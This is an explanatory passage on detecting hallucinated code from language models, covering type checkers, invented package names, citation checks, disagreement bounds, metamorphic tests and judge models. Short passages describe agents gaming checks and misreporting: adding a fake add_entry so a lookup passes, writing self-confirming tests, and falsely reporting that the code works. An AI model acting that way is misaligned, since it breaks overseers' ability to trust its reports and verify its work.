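Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is always possible when the examples include labelled errors. The detector reads a list that eventually includes every possible output, each labelled correct or incorrect. It can assume that the model is sound until it meets an incorrect output that the model can produce, and then permanently classify the model as hallucinating. If the model hallucinates, such an output must eventually appear on the list. In the example, a rejected call with account number 501 would be enough to change the detector's answer.

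Both results concern what happens eventually, with no limit on how many examples the detector may need. They also assume perfect labels and address whether the model ever hallucinates rather than whether a particular output is wrong. A detector could still be right 95% of the time on ordinary code despite the negative result, and the positive result doesn't show that a few hundred labelled errors will be enough. Still, the results give the company a reason to keep the drafts its engineers reject as well as the code they accept.

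The library's source code contains a complete list of its functions, which is better than a sample of correct code for checking function names. A static check can reject add_entry because it isn't on the list, without needing any labelled errors. No such list exists for all the correct and incorrect ways to use post_entry. The company would have to collect errors, such as the mix-up of dollars and cents, as engineers find them, or write down what the function is supposed to do.

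## Checking generated code against the project itself

Looking up add_entry in the library's list of functions is the simplest check that a repository allows. Type checkers, compilers and code search tools go further by comparing the names, arguments and types in generated code with those in the project and its installed packages.

### From names to types

Suppose the accounting library is a Python module named `ledger`, and the agent's code contains these two functions:

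```python
import ledger

def refund(account: str, dollars: int) -> None:
    ledger.post_entry(account, dollars)

def reverse_fee(account: str, dollars: int) -> None:
    ledger.add_entry(account, dollars)
```

A static checker, which examines code without running it, goes through five steps:

1. It parses the code into a syntax tree, a structure in which each import, call and argument is a separate node. Code with a missing bracket fails here.
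2. It lists the names the code uses and works out where each one comes from. If the agent had written `import ledger as lg`, the checker would treat `lg` as `ledger`.
3. It looks up each name in the file, the rest of the project, the standard library and the installed packages. It finds a definition for `ledger.post_entry` but none for `ledger.add_entry`, so it reports an error.
4. It compares the arguments with the function's parameters. `post_entry(account)` would fail because an argument is missing, and `post_entry(account, amount_usd=40)` would fail because the function has no parameter with that name.
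5. It compares types. Passing text as the amount would fail.

Compilers for languages such as Java and Go do all of this before a program can run. Python checks only the syntax in advance, so Python programmers who want the other steps run a separate type checker.

In this example, the type check doesn't catch the mix-up of dollars and cents because both amounts are whole numbers. The library's developers could define a `Cents` type and have `post_entry` accept nothing else, so that the checker would reject a plain number. Even without `Cents`, the checker would reject dollars stored as a decimal such as 40.00, though only by luck. In both cases, an agent can write `Cents(dollars)` or `int(dollars)`, which removes the type error but leaves the bug.

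The note about retries passes every step. The only code name in it is post_entry, which exists, and the rest is English.

### How much type checkers catch

Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how well this works on three sets of Python tasks that come with tests. DS-1000 has 1,000 data science problems that use seven libraries, ODEX has 945 problems that use 79, and BigCodeBench, which Klassert also used, covers 139.

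The researchers compared four detectors. The first two were the type checkers Mypy, which relies on type annotations, and Pyright, which also infers types where there are no annotations. Both used automatically generated stubs, which are files listing a library's functions and their types. The third was a formal grammar, built from the libraries' documentation, that accepts a library call only if it fits a documented function. As a baseline, they asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, whether each program would run.

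The table shows the share of library hallucinations each detector caught, as a range across the six models that wrote the code.

| Detector | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| Asking o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Mypy and the grammar did best on missing modules and failed imports, which can be detected with a simple lookup. Pyright was better at wrong types and missing attributes, because it can trace a value through the program and infer its type. o3-mini was poor at recognising invented imports but helped somewhat when a value changed type partway through the program.

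The paper also reports a precision of 1 for library hallucinations in nearly every case. It seems to calculate this only over programs that contain a hallucination, where every alarm is correct by definition. Precision over all programs and all errors is more informative, and for Pyright it ranged from 28% to 95%. It was 34% on the programs GPT-4 wrote for BigCodeBench, so about two thirds of the programs Pyright flagged there ran without an error.

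#### The estimated upper limit

The researchers examined about 200 library hallucinations from each benchmark by hand to find out how much static tools could improve. For each one, they recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the program, whether the tool had flagged it for the right reason, and whether a static tool could plausibly have caught the error.

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Plausibly detectable |
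|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The misplaced alarms in the middle column matter because an engineer who finds nothing wrong at the flagged line may approve the program. Some of those on ODEX involved `datetime`, a Python module that contains a class of the same name. The ODEX sample seems to have been harder than the full set, since Pyright alone caught at least 26% of each model's hallucinations in the full set.

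Many of the errors that tools missed but could have caught involve values that change type. In a popular data library, averaging one column returns one type of object, and selecting two columns returns another. Tools missed other errors because the type stubs were vague. One program passed a list of pairs to a NumPy function that requires a one-dimensional array, and neither type checker reported an error because the stub didn't specify dimensions.

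The last column is the paper's estimate of the upper limit for static analysis. It depends on the annotators' judgement of what a better tool could do, although two annotators who labelled the same third of the sample agreed well. It also partly reflects faults in the benchmarks. On ODEX and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the apparent hallucinations came from tasks that didn't specify the input or output clearly, and a code checker can't detect requirements missing from the task.

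For the accounting company, the limit could be lower still, because the study's count leaves out silent errors such as dollars for cents.

### Perfect precision on 39 clean programs

Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues report much better results for a simpler tool in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (2026; AST stands for abstract syntax tree). Their checker imports each library, lists its public functions, and compares every call in the generated code with that list. It also has a few rules about meaning, such as that `read_excel` shouldn't open a `.csv` file. It flagged 141 of the 161 programs that contained hallucinations and none of the 39 that didn't, and it took less than 0.2 seconds to check all 200.

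The test set makes these results hard to generalise. GPT-5 wrote the programs at the researchers' request, using five very popular libraries, and the researchers selected errors of the types their tool targets. Of the 161 errors, 110 were mistyped names such as `pd.read_exel`, 48 were missing imports, and only three were real functions used in the wrong context, of which the checker caught one.

Thirty-nine sound programs are also too few to establish perfect precision. With no false alarms among them, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from zero to 9%. If 50 of every 1,000 programs contained a hallucination, a 9% false-positive rate would reduce precision to about a third.

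The tool also corrects errors by substituting the most similar real name, which fixed 77% of the hallucinated programs. In one failure, it changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` when the task needed `np.mean`. If the accounting library also had a function named `void_entry`, which cancels an entry, the tool would replace `add_entry` with it, because turning "add" into "void" takes three single-letter edits and turning it into "post" takes four. The program would then cancel entries instead of crashing. Showing an engineer the suggestion is safer than applying it automatically.

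### Results in seven languages

Most of these studies use Python, but *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) covers seven languages with 1,951 pairs of code completions. In each pair, one completion is correct and the other differs only in an invented method, parameter, variable or import. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the false versions for code from public GitHub projects. The researchers ran every pair in a container, a sealed environment with the necessary packages, and kept a pair only if the correct version worked and the false one failed with the expected error. Three experts reviewed the remaining pairs.

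Every hallucination in this benchmark fails when compiled or run, so the benchmark can't measure how many hallucinations a compiler would miss. It does show how often a reader without a compiler misses them. Eight judge models saw each completion in its file, with no access to the project or the packages. For five of the eight, the table gives the share of pairs in which the judge accepted the correct version and rejected the hallucinated one.

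| Judge | All pairs | Imports | Methods | Parameters | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.1% | 83.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 88.2% | 75.4% | 92.7% | 87.2% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.8% | 80.3% | 78.4% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 67.9% | 84.2% | 79.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 46.1% | 58.0% |

Judges did best on undefined variables, which they can check by reading the file. Imports were the hardest type for five of the eight judges, although the paper states that they were hardest for all eight. Yet imports are among the easiest things for a tool to check, because it only has to look for the module in the installed package. A company with access to the packages has little reason to use a judge model to check imports.

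The pairs are harder than ordinary code because the researchers selected ones that had fooled a panel of four judges. That panel included GPT-5.2-Codex but no Claude model, so the comparison between the two families may be somewhat unfair to GPT-5.2-Codex.

Erfanian and colleagues also had 11 open models fill in the missing code themselves. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, produced working code for 84.5% of the gaps. Java was the easiest language and Rust the hardest. Both have strict compilers, which catch more mistakes before the program runs but don't seem to stop a model from making them.

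### Invented package names

Models also invent the names of packages, the libraries that programmers install from registries such as npm or, for Python, PyPI. These names matter more than other invented names because attackers can register them, as Spracklen warned.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. In a study that put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The gap between open and commercial models has therefore closed, at least for DeepSeek, but the best commercial models have hardly improved.

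Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates because of two mistakes that any company could make. One was comparing names with a saved copy of the registries from 2025, which lacked packages registered since then. The other was treating import names as package names, although the two can differ. For example, Python code that contains `import cv2` needs a package named `opencv-python`. Correcting both mistakes cut every model's rate by about a fifth.

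At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had once hosted malware that the registries later removed. About 1% of the invented names acquired a real package within six months. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), Raj and Sahu therefore supplement the registry lookup with a classifier that uses ten features of a package's name and registry record to find suspicious packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead monitors package names as the model writes them. The paper also warns that an agent that installs a malicious package may run the attacker's code in its own environment, where the code could steal data.

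If the accounting library is an internal package, a lookup on PyPI won't find it, even though the agent's import is correct. An attacker who learns the internal name can also register it publicly, and as Churilov notes, a package manager may then install the public package without warning. The company should therefore check names against its own registry and its list of approved packages before checking a public registry.

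### Searching the project for the right function

A failed lookup shows that a name is wrong but not what the agent should have written. The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five functions from each of ten open-source projects, in which 44% of completions misused at least one API. Putting the whole project into the prompt would supply the missing facts, but most projects are too big for that, so something has to select the relevant parts.

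Aryaz Eghbali and Michael Pradel built *De-Hallucinator* (2024) to check generated code against the project. It indexes all the functions in the project. One version searches the index with the original prompt, and another has the model write a first draft and searches with that. Pradel told *Communications of the ACM* that an invented name often resembles the real one, so searching for the invented name can find the real function.

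In the accounting example, the draft calls `add_entry(account, dollars)`. A search for similar functions finds `post_entry(account, amount_cents)`, and the system adds this to the prompt and runs the model again. The new draft might also correct the units, which the search wasn't designed to check, because the parameter name includes `cents`. A parameter named just `amount` would not provide that clue.

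CodeGen 2.5, an older open model, got about 1.5 times as many API calls right with De-Hallucinator as without it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues point out that the evaluation compared the code with the original text and didn't confirm that it ran. De-Hallucinator changes the prompt but doesn't check the final answer, so the company would still need to look up the names in the new draft.

### What a valid citation proves

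Arafat (2025) applies retrieval to explanations of code, such as the agent's note about retries. The system splits a repository into functions and classes and searches them by keyword and meaning. It then adds files connected to the best results through imports. A language model answers the question from these chunks and must cite the file and line numbers it relied on.

Following the imports helps because 62% of the 180 test questions needed evidence from more than one file. It raised the share of those questions with complete evidence from 58% to 82%. In the accounting library, the code that determines whether a repeated call creates another entry may well be in a different file from post_entry.

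The software then checks the citations. If the model cites lines a to b, and a retrieved chunk from the same file covers lines c to d, the citation is valid when

a ≤ d and c ≤ b

In other words, the two ranges must share at least one line. Arafat reports 92% citation accuracy with zero hallucinations over 30 Python repositories.

An answer counts as accurate if it has at least one valid citation, whatever else it contains. In about a third of the accurate answers, the model provided no valid citation, so the software added the location of the top search result. The paper's breakdown gives hallucination rates of 2% to 19%, depending on the model, so "zero" seems to mean that no invalid citation got past the check, or to refer to a smaller test with 30 questions about two related projects.

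The check establishes that the cited file exists and that the model was shown at least part of the cited passage, so it rules out invented files. It doesn't establish that the passage supports the claim. Suppose `post_entry` is on lines 40 to 58 of `ledger.py`, and the agent cites those lines for the false claim that calling it twice is safe. The citation would pass. If the agent left out the citation, the software might add it, which would make the false claim look better supported. A citation to lines 50 to 400 would also pass, even if the file had only 90 lines.

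Arafat acknowledges as a limitation that the check "cannot assess correctness". To test the claim about retries, someone would have to read the cited lines and work out what the code does, or give them to a judge model, which may get it wrong.

A valid citation does make that reading quicker. Five developers took 6.8 minutes per question with their usual tools and 2.7 minutes with Arafat's system. However, they used the system second, on the same questions, so some of the improvement must be due to practice.

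### Agents that search, compile and repair

Current coding agents can search the project and compile and run their code, so they do much of this checking themselves. Pradel, who helped develop RepairAgent, which fixes bugs this way, told Communications of the ACM that its code search has "the nice benefit of also handling hallucinations". This is a developer's opinion and not a measurement, but it makes sense, because running the accounting code would soon reveal that add_entry doesn't exist.

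*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) tried a simple version of the loop on a task from the car industry. The models had to write a program that turns off the windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. Programs read and control such parts through named signals from a published standard. After each attempt, the researchers gave the model the errors from static analysis and from running the code, allowing up to four repairs.

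| What the prompt contained | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| The task and 20 real signals | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| The task, the signals and a partly written program | Correct after two repairs | Correct after one repair | Failed |

Given only the task, all three models invented signals, and fixing one error sometimes caused several new ones. Given the list of signals, they stopped inventing names but used `Wiping.System.Mode` where the task needed `Wiping.Mode`. A name lookup would miss this error because both signals exist. Given the partly written program, Codex twice produced code that left the wipers on while the bonnet was open, then responded that the task was impossible.

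The study's scoring has the same weakness as the detector measures discussed earlier. It deducts 0.2 for an error that stops the program and 0.1 for a wrong signal, so a program that runs but leaves the wipers moving near someone's hands can score higher than one that crashes immediately. The study also covered only one task and used models that are now old, and seven smaller models produced nothing usable.

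Miranda-Pena and colleagues have more data on repair, also from older models. They gave o3-mini each failed program with its error and asked it to fix the program. The table shows the results for GPT-4's programs on DS-1000.

| Repair method | Programs that run | Programs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 47.7% |
| o3-mini alone | 85.3% | 49.3% |
| o3-mini with Pyright's report | 82.1% | 48.7% |

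Repair by o3-mini alone got another 8.5% of the programs to run, but only another 1.6% passed the tests, so most of the newly running programs were still wrong. Without the tests, these repairs would have replaced crashes with errors that go unnoticed. With the accounting library, an agent could replace add_entry with post_entry after the first crash, pass dollars to it, and report that everything now works.

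Preventing invalid calls during generation also doesn't guarantee that the code does what the task requires. The researchers used their grammar to block any token that would create an undocumented library call, which added about 12 seconds per answer. One small model stopped using an invalid parameter in a plotting function and chose valid ones instead, but its code still didn't draw the horizontal plot the task required. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the rate of library hallucinations fell in six and rose in three.

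Newer agents can repeat the loop many more times and are better at programming, so they should leave fewer invented names in the code. It is unclear how many fewer, because benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro don't measure this.

### When the project gives the wrong answer

A lookup is only as good as the record of what exists, and there are several ways for that record to be wrong.

Python programs can create functions while they run, and a Python function can accept any keyword argument. If post_entry accepted any keyword argument, `amount_usd=40` would raise no error, and the library might ignore it. Erfanian and colleagues found only 22 usable examples of invented parameters in Python, compared with 86 in TypeScript, because so many Python functions accept any keyword argument. By default, mypy also skips the body of any function without type annotations, so it might not check the types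 in the refund routine.

Some code doesn't exist until a build tool writes it, for example from a description of a database. A checker that reads the repository before the build will report calls to this code as hallucinations. Compiling the whole project avoids that problem but requires a working environment, which can be hard to set up even for public code. Only about 5% of the files Erfanian and colleagues collected could run without other files from the same project. About 40% of the completion pairs made from those files passed the checks on the first attempt, and about 75% passed after a model repaired the environment. A checker that treated every failed build as a hallucination would have raised many false alarms.

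Real names can look invented when a package is missing or its version has changed. Miranda-Pena and colleagues list `tf.Session()` and `from sklearn.externals import joblib` as examples of imaginary features, but both worked in earlier versions of their libraries. Another of their examples, `numpy_indexed`, is a real package that wasn't installed in the test environment. In all three cases the code is wrong for that environment, but the model didn't make up the names, so the fix may be to install a package or change a version rather than rewrite the code. The checker should use the exact versions that the project runs in production, which may differ from those on an engineer's laptop.

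An index also goes out of date whenever somebody edits the code. Arafat's system updates its index after each change, because moving a function by five or ten lines can invalidate a citation. An agent's own edits can make the check unreliable too. If an agent is told that add_entry doesn't exist, it might add a function with that name to the project. The next lookup would find the function, even if it did nothing sensible. The company can prevent this by checking names against the repository as it was before the agent started, and by having an engineer review every function the agent adds.

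## Checking behaviour and explanations without a reference answer

A refund routine that passes dollars to post_entry gets through every check on names and types and runs without an error message. Someone has to check what it does to find the mistake. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work by Fan and colleagues in which most model-written solutions to easy and medium programming puzzles were incorrect. Of the incorrect solutions, 57% didn't properly implement the task at all.

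A test oracle is a way to decide whether a program's output on a given input is correct. The accounting company doesn't have one for new code. It asked the agent to write a refund routine because it didn't already have a correct one, so it has nothing to compare the agent's version with.

### Comparing what programs do

The company can still compare the agent's programs with each other:

1. Ask the agent for several programs for the same task, such as ten.
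2. Generate a set of inputs.
3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm.
4. Group the programs whose outputs match on every input.

This resembles semantic entropy, except that the groups depend on behaviour instead of a model's judgement about meaning.

The comparison has to include everything the program is supposed to change. A refund routine returns no value, so a detector that compared only return values would put every version in one group. The company would have to run the routines with a test ledger and compare the entries they create.

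Valentin and colleagues generate the inputs by fuzzing, which randomly alters a few example inputs, for instance by adding 10 to a number or deleting a character from a piece of text. If two programs differ on 1% of inputs, they will look identical about 37% of the time when tested on 100 random inputs, but less than 1% of the time when tested on 500.

### Incoherence and its bound

Valentin and colleagues call the rate of disagreement incoherence. Let P₁ and P₂ be two programs that the model writes independently for the same task, X a random input, and f the correct function, which nobody needs to know. The incoherence I and the error rate E are

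I = P(P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X))

E = P(P₁(X) ≠ f(X))

If both programs are right on an input, they both output f(X), so they agree. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. The probability of disagreement therefore can't exceed the sum of the two programs' error probabilities, which are equal because the same model wrote both:

I ≤ P(P₁(X) ≠ f(X)) + P(P₂(X) ≠ f(X)) = 2E

So the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate.

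Suppose six of the agent's ten routines record 4,000 cents for a 40-dollar refund and the other four record 40. If the company picks two routines at random, allowing the same one twice, they disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The error rate is therefore at least half that, or 0.24. The six are right, so the true error rate is 0.4, but the bound would be the same if the four were right and the true rate were 0.6.

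Knowing the groups gives a tighter bound. Only one output can be correct, and even the largest group leaves out four routines, so at least four must be wrong, which gives a minimum error rate of 0.4. The published bound is much closer to the true error rate when errors are rare. If one program in 100 is wrong, the disagreement rate is 0.0198 and the bound is 0.0099, just below the true rate of 0.01.

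Valentin and colleagues say that this method never produces false positives, which is true if every input has exactly one correct output. But if the request doesn't mention negative refunds, one routine may reject a refund of minus five dollars and another may ignore it, and both may be acceptable. Fuzzing easily produces inputs like this.

An alarm also applies to the batch of programs as a whole and doesn't identify which ones are wrong. If only one of the ten routines is wrong, the alarm is correct, but a company that responded by discarding the first routine would probably be discarding good code.

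### How many errors disagreement reveals

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on short Python tasks, 426 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Among tasks with some error, the detection rate is the share on which the programs disagreed. The last two columns compare the average error rate over all HumanEval tasks with the rate on tasks where the programs did not disagree.

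| Model | Detection rate, MBPP | Detection rate, HumanEval | Error rate, all HumanEval tasks | Error rate, no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 72% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 69% | 66% | 10.5% | 4.7% |

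The method worked well on average but worst on the two Claude models, which made the fewest errors on HumanEval. Claude 4 Opus's programs hardly ever disagreed there, and they were almost as likely to be wrong on tasks where they agreed as on any other task, so agreement was almost no evidence that they were correct. It was much stronger evidence for the small Llama model. If newer models are even more consistent, the method will miss even more of their errors.

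Some of these shared errors may come from the benchmarks. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a task description can be ambiguous or a reference solution wrong. The error rate on MBPP was 27% for both Claude models and 30% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that unclear tasks cause some of the errors.

The researchers also ranked the 16 models by how many tasks produced no disagreement. This ranking closely matched the one based on correct answers, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Ranking models this way could save a lot of work in building benchmarks, but it would favour a model that repeated the same mistake every time. It is also little help to a company checking whether one refund routine works.

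Writing more programs helps more than generating more inputs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate was 40% with two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with 50. Ten programs cost about two cents per task. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the rate only from 68% to 74%.

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes the model pick less probable tokens more often, increased the detection rate from 54% to 81%. Part of this gain may come from errors that the model made only because of the higher temperature, since these also count as detections.

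### Choosing the largest group

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison to decide whether to return a program. The system returns a program from the largest group if that group contains at least a chosen share of the programs, and abstains otherwise.

Programs can be grouped by behaviour, on the expectation that correct ones behave alike however they're written and random errors scatter over many small groups. If a model gives each of two differently written but equivalent programs a probability of 0.3, their group has a probability of 0.6. A detector based on token probabilities would treat them as separate answers.

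On LiveCodeBench, two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, each wrote 50 programs per task. A program picked at random from these was correct about 35% of the time. With a threshold that limited errors to 2% of the programs it returned, the system solved 36.8% of the tasks. With a stricter threshold, it made no errors but solved only 15.6%.

These figures leave out seven of the 219 tasks because those tasks accept several different answers, such as a list in any order. Including them lowers the 36.8% to 31.1%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose their thresholds on the same tasks they used to report results. The stricter threshold let through only 33 programs. None had an error, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%, even before allowing for how they chose the threshold.

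The largest group was wrong on about half of the remaining 212 tasks. On 52 tasks its programs were too slow, which comparing outputs isn't designed to detect. On 22 they were incomplete or had one-line slips, on 17 they used the wrong algorithm, and on 14 they overlooked a stated constraint. So simple slips don't always produce different outputs, though Ravuri and Amarasinghe found that high-confidence errors came mostly from misunderstandings.

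On HumanEval, four wrong programs passed the 2% threshold, all because the model had misread the task. The researchers added a clarifying sentence to each description, and the model then solved all four with high confidence. They knew which descriptions to clarify because the benchmark has tests. Without tests, the accounting company would not have known that the four original answers were wrong.

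### When every program passes dollars

A shared mistake makes both methods fail on the refund routine. In this example, the correct routines all record cents, and the test inputs don't include a refund of zero.

| Routines that pass dollars | Disagreement rate | Lower bound on error | True error rate | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 60%, correct |
| 8 of 10 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 80%, wrong |
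| 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100%, wrong |

When all ten routines make the mistake, their outputs no longer disagree, so functional clustering reports its highest possible confidence in a routine that pays 40 cents. Running more inputs won't change this.

Sampling from several models might help. Ravuri and Amarasinghe observe that different models tend to disagree where one model would settle on a single flawed reading. But models that learned from similar public code may all make the same mistake, such as treating an amount as dollars.

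Fuzzing could miss the error about retries for another reason. A lost connection isn't an argument of the refund routine, so fuzzing the routine's arguments will never produce one. Somebody still has to simulate it.

### Tests from the same model

A company can also ask the agent to write tests. Gao and colleagues include unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, among the methods researchers use against code hallucinations. A typical test has an input and an expected output, so the agent needs a source for the expected output.

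Suppose the test ledger can list an account's entries, and the agent writes this test:

```python
def test_refund():
    refund("A-17", 40)
    assert ledger.entries("A-17")[-1].amount == 40
```

The agent has again assumed that the ledger holds dollars. Its faulty routine passes the test, while a correct routine records 4,000 and fails. An agent told to edit the code until the tests pass would then break a correct routine.

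Generated tests are more useful when the request itself contains the expected result. In the study by Li and colleagues, for example, one program used a row's sum instead of its average. The request included the target average, so a model could write a test for it without special knowledge of the library. An employee's request for a refund routine doesn't include the fact that the ledger is in cents, so a test based only on that request could miss an error in the units.

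Ravuri and Amarasinghe avoid wrong expected outputs by asking the model only for inputs. But if the model's program fails to handle a case, its inputs may omit that case too. Valentin and colleagues were similarly concerned that a model's code might look better on inputs from that model than on inputs from another, so they started from the inputs supplied with the benchmarks.

For the refund routine, the company could take expected outputs from past refunds that its accountants have checked. One record of a 40-dollar refund with the amount 4,000 would expose the error.

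### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks a relation between the outputs of two or more runs, so it doesn't need the correct output for any of them. For example, doubling a customer's refund should double the ledger entry.

Some relations are much more useful than others. The last relation in this table uses the company's existing charge routine, which correctly records a 40-dollar charge as 4,000 cents.

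| Relation | Routine that passes dollars | Correct routine |
|---|---|---|
| Refunding 80 dollars records twice as much as refunding 40 | Passes, with 80 and 40 | Passes, with 8,000 and 4,000 |
| Refunds of 15 and 25 dollars add up to a refund of 40 | Passes, with 15 + 25 = 40 | Passes, with 1,500 + 2,500 = 4,000 |
| A 40-dollar charge and a 40-dollar refund cancel out | Fails, leaving 3,960 cents | Passes |

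The first two relations compare the routine only with itself, so they hold whatever unit it uses. The third compares it with code that already uses the right unit. An agent that wrote its own relations could easily produce many like the first two and report that they all pass.

A failed metamorphic test shows an error only if the relation it tests has to hold. For example, if the company limits refunds to 50 dollars, a correct routine will break the rule about doubling.

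The same method can test some claims in an explanation. For example, the agent's claim that retries are safe implies that calling post_entry twice has the same effect as calling it once. An engineer can try both on the test ledger and count the entries. Two calls create two entries, so the claim is false. The test ledger has to use the real library, because a simplified imitation written by the agent might repeat the agent's mistake and ignore the second call.

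### Review comments and commit messages

Many statements about code, such as those in commit messages and review comments, can't easily be turned into tests. A commit message is a short description that a programmer stores with a change. A review comment points out a problem or suggests an improvement before the team accepts the change. Language models now write both, usually from a diff.

In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) measured how often generated review comments and commit messages are wrong. They trained three small models for the two tasks: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and CCT5, which has 220 million parameters. Two annotators labelled 792 review comments and 804 commit messages.

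| Label | Review comments | Commit messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 43–47% | 14–22% |
| Annotators unsure | 22–43% | 6–16% |

The paper rounds these rates to about 50% and 20%. In one of its examples, a comment recommended changing the name `orderPathKey` to `orderPath`, but `orderPathKey` appeared nowhere in the change. In another, a commit message described a fix for version 3 of a protocol, but the code handled versions below 3.

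The definition of hallucination is broad enough to include text that doesn't serve its intended purpose, such as the review comment "This is a temporary fix", which reads more like a commit message. Without this category, the hallucination rate for review comments falls to about 29% for Llama and 27% for Qwen but stays at 46% for CCT5.

The annotators were often unsure about a comment because it mentioned a function or default value that the diff didn't show. Depending on how many of the unsure comments were wrong, Llama's true rate could be from 46% to 88%. In the pilot rounds, the annotators also agreed only moderately on labels before they discussed their differences.

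Liu and colleagues excluded commercial models because of cost, so these rates don't show how often a current coding agent would write a false comment.

They also tested 26 automatic measures on the labelled text, including token probabilities, similarity to the code, and how strongly each part of the diff influenced the output. The best single measure had an AUROC of 0.57 for review comments and 0.62 for commit messages. Combining measures that need no human-written reference raised the scores to 0.66 and 0.75.

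The combinations were about 82% accurate for review comments and 79% for commit messages, which is about what giving every output the same label would achieve. Roughly 81% of the review comments in that test were hallucinated, so flagging all of them would have been about 81% accurate, and flagging none of the commit messages would have been about 79% accurate.

### HalluJudge

A judge model can read the diff and the comment together, which these measures don't really do. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on private code at Atlassian, which makes software for development teams. More than 4,000 of its engineers use an automatic reviewer that writes over 40,000 comments a month.

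HalluJudge defines hallucination claim by claim. Let D be the diff and C a review comment that makes the claims c₁ to cₙ. Each claim gets a grounding value:

G(cᵢ) = 1 if something in D directly supports cᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The comment is hallucinated if G(cᵢ) = 0 for at least one claim, even if all its other claims are supported. Partial support counts as no support.

In one of the paper's examples, a programmer replaces a function call that waits for its result with one that doesn't. The reviewer warns that the change is vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The diff contains no query, so nothing in it supports the warning.

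The prompts follow this definition only loosely, because they ask the judge to give the whole comment a single score from 0 (fully aligned with the diff) to 4 (completely misaligned). Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tried four prompting strategies with two judges, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1.

| Strategy | What the prompt asks for or adds | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A score, based on the definition and the scale | 0.82 | 0.75 |
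| Few-shot | The same, with one worked example for each of the five scores | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Multi-step reasoning | Tracing each claim to lines that support or contradict it, then checking for conflicts and missing context | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Tree of thoughts | Arguing that the comment is aligned, arguing that it isn't, matching claims to lines, checking for claims that need outside context, and weighing the results | 0.85 | 0.76 |

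The test data were 143 comments on 97 changes from 14 internal projects in five programming languages. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 wrote the comments. Human annotators labelled 32 of them (22%) as hallucinated, and their separate labels agreed well.

With so few comments, the gap between 0.85 and 0.82 could easily be due to chance. Averaging the scores from all four strategies didn't help either, and gave Gemini 3 an F1 of 0.81. This isn't surprising, since the same model produced all four scores.

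The published scores, including F1, are probably averages over the hallucinated and the sound comments. The paper reports a recall of 0.85 for the best judge, but no number of detections out of 32 gives that figure, since catching 27 would give 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88. If the average weights each group by its size, a judge that never flagged a comment would have an F1 of about 0.68.

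The cost is low. Direct prompting with Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.82 and cost $0.009 per comment, which is the figure often quoted. The tree-of-thoughts prompt reached 0.85 and cost about $0.014 per comment. For 40,000 comments a month, direct prompting would cost $360 and the tree-of-thoughts prompt about $560.

### What developers like and what is true

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues then compared the judge's decisions with developers' reactions. Over three months they collected 2,000 comments, of which 557 had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When Gemini 3 was the judge and was prompted directly, developers liked 69% of the comments it approved (consistency), and it approved 65% of the comments they liked (coverage). The paper averages these to get its headline figure of 67% alignment with developer preference.

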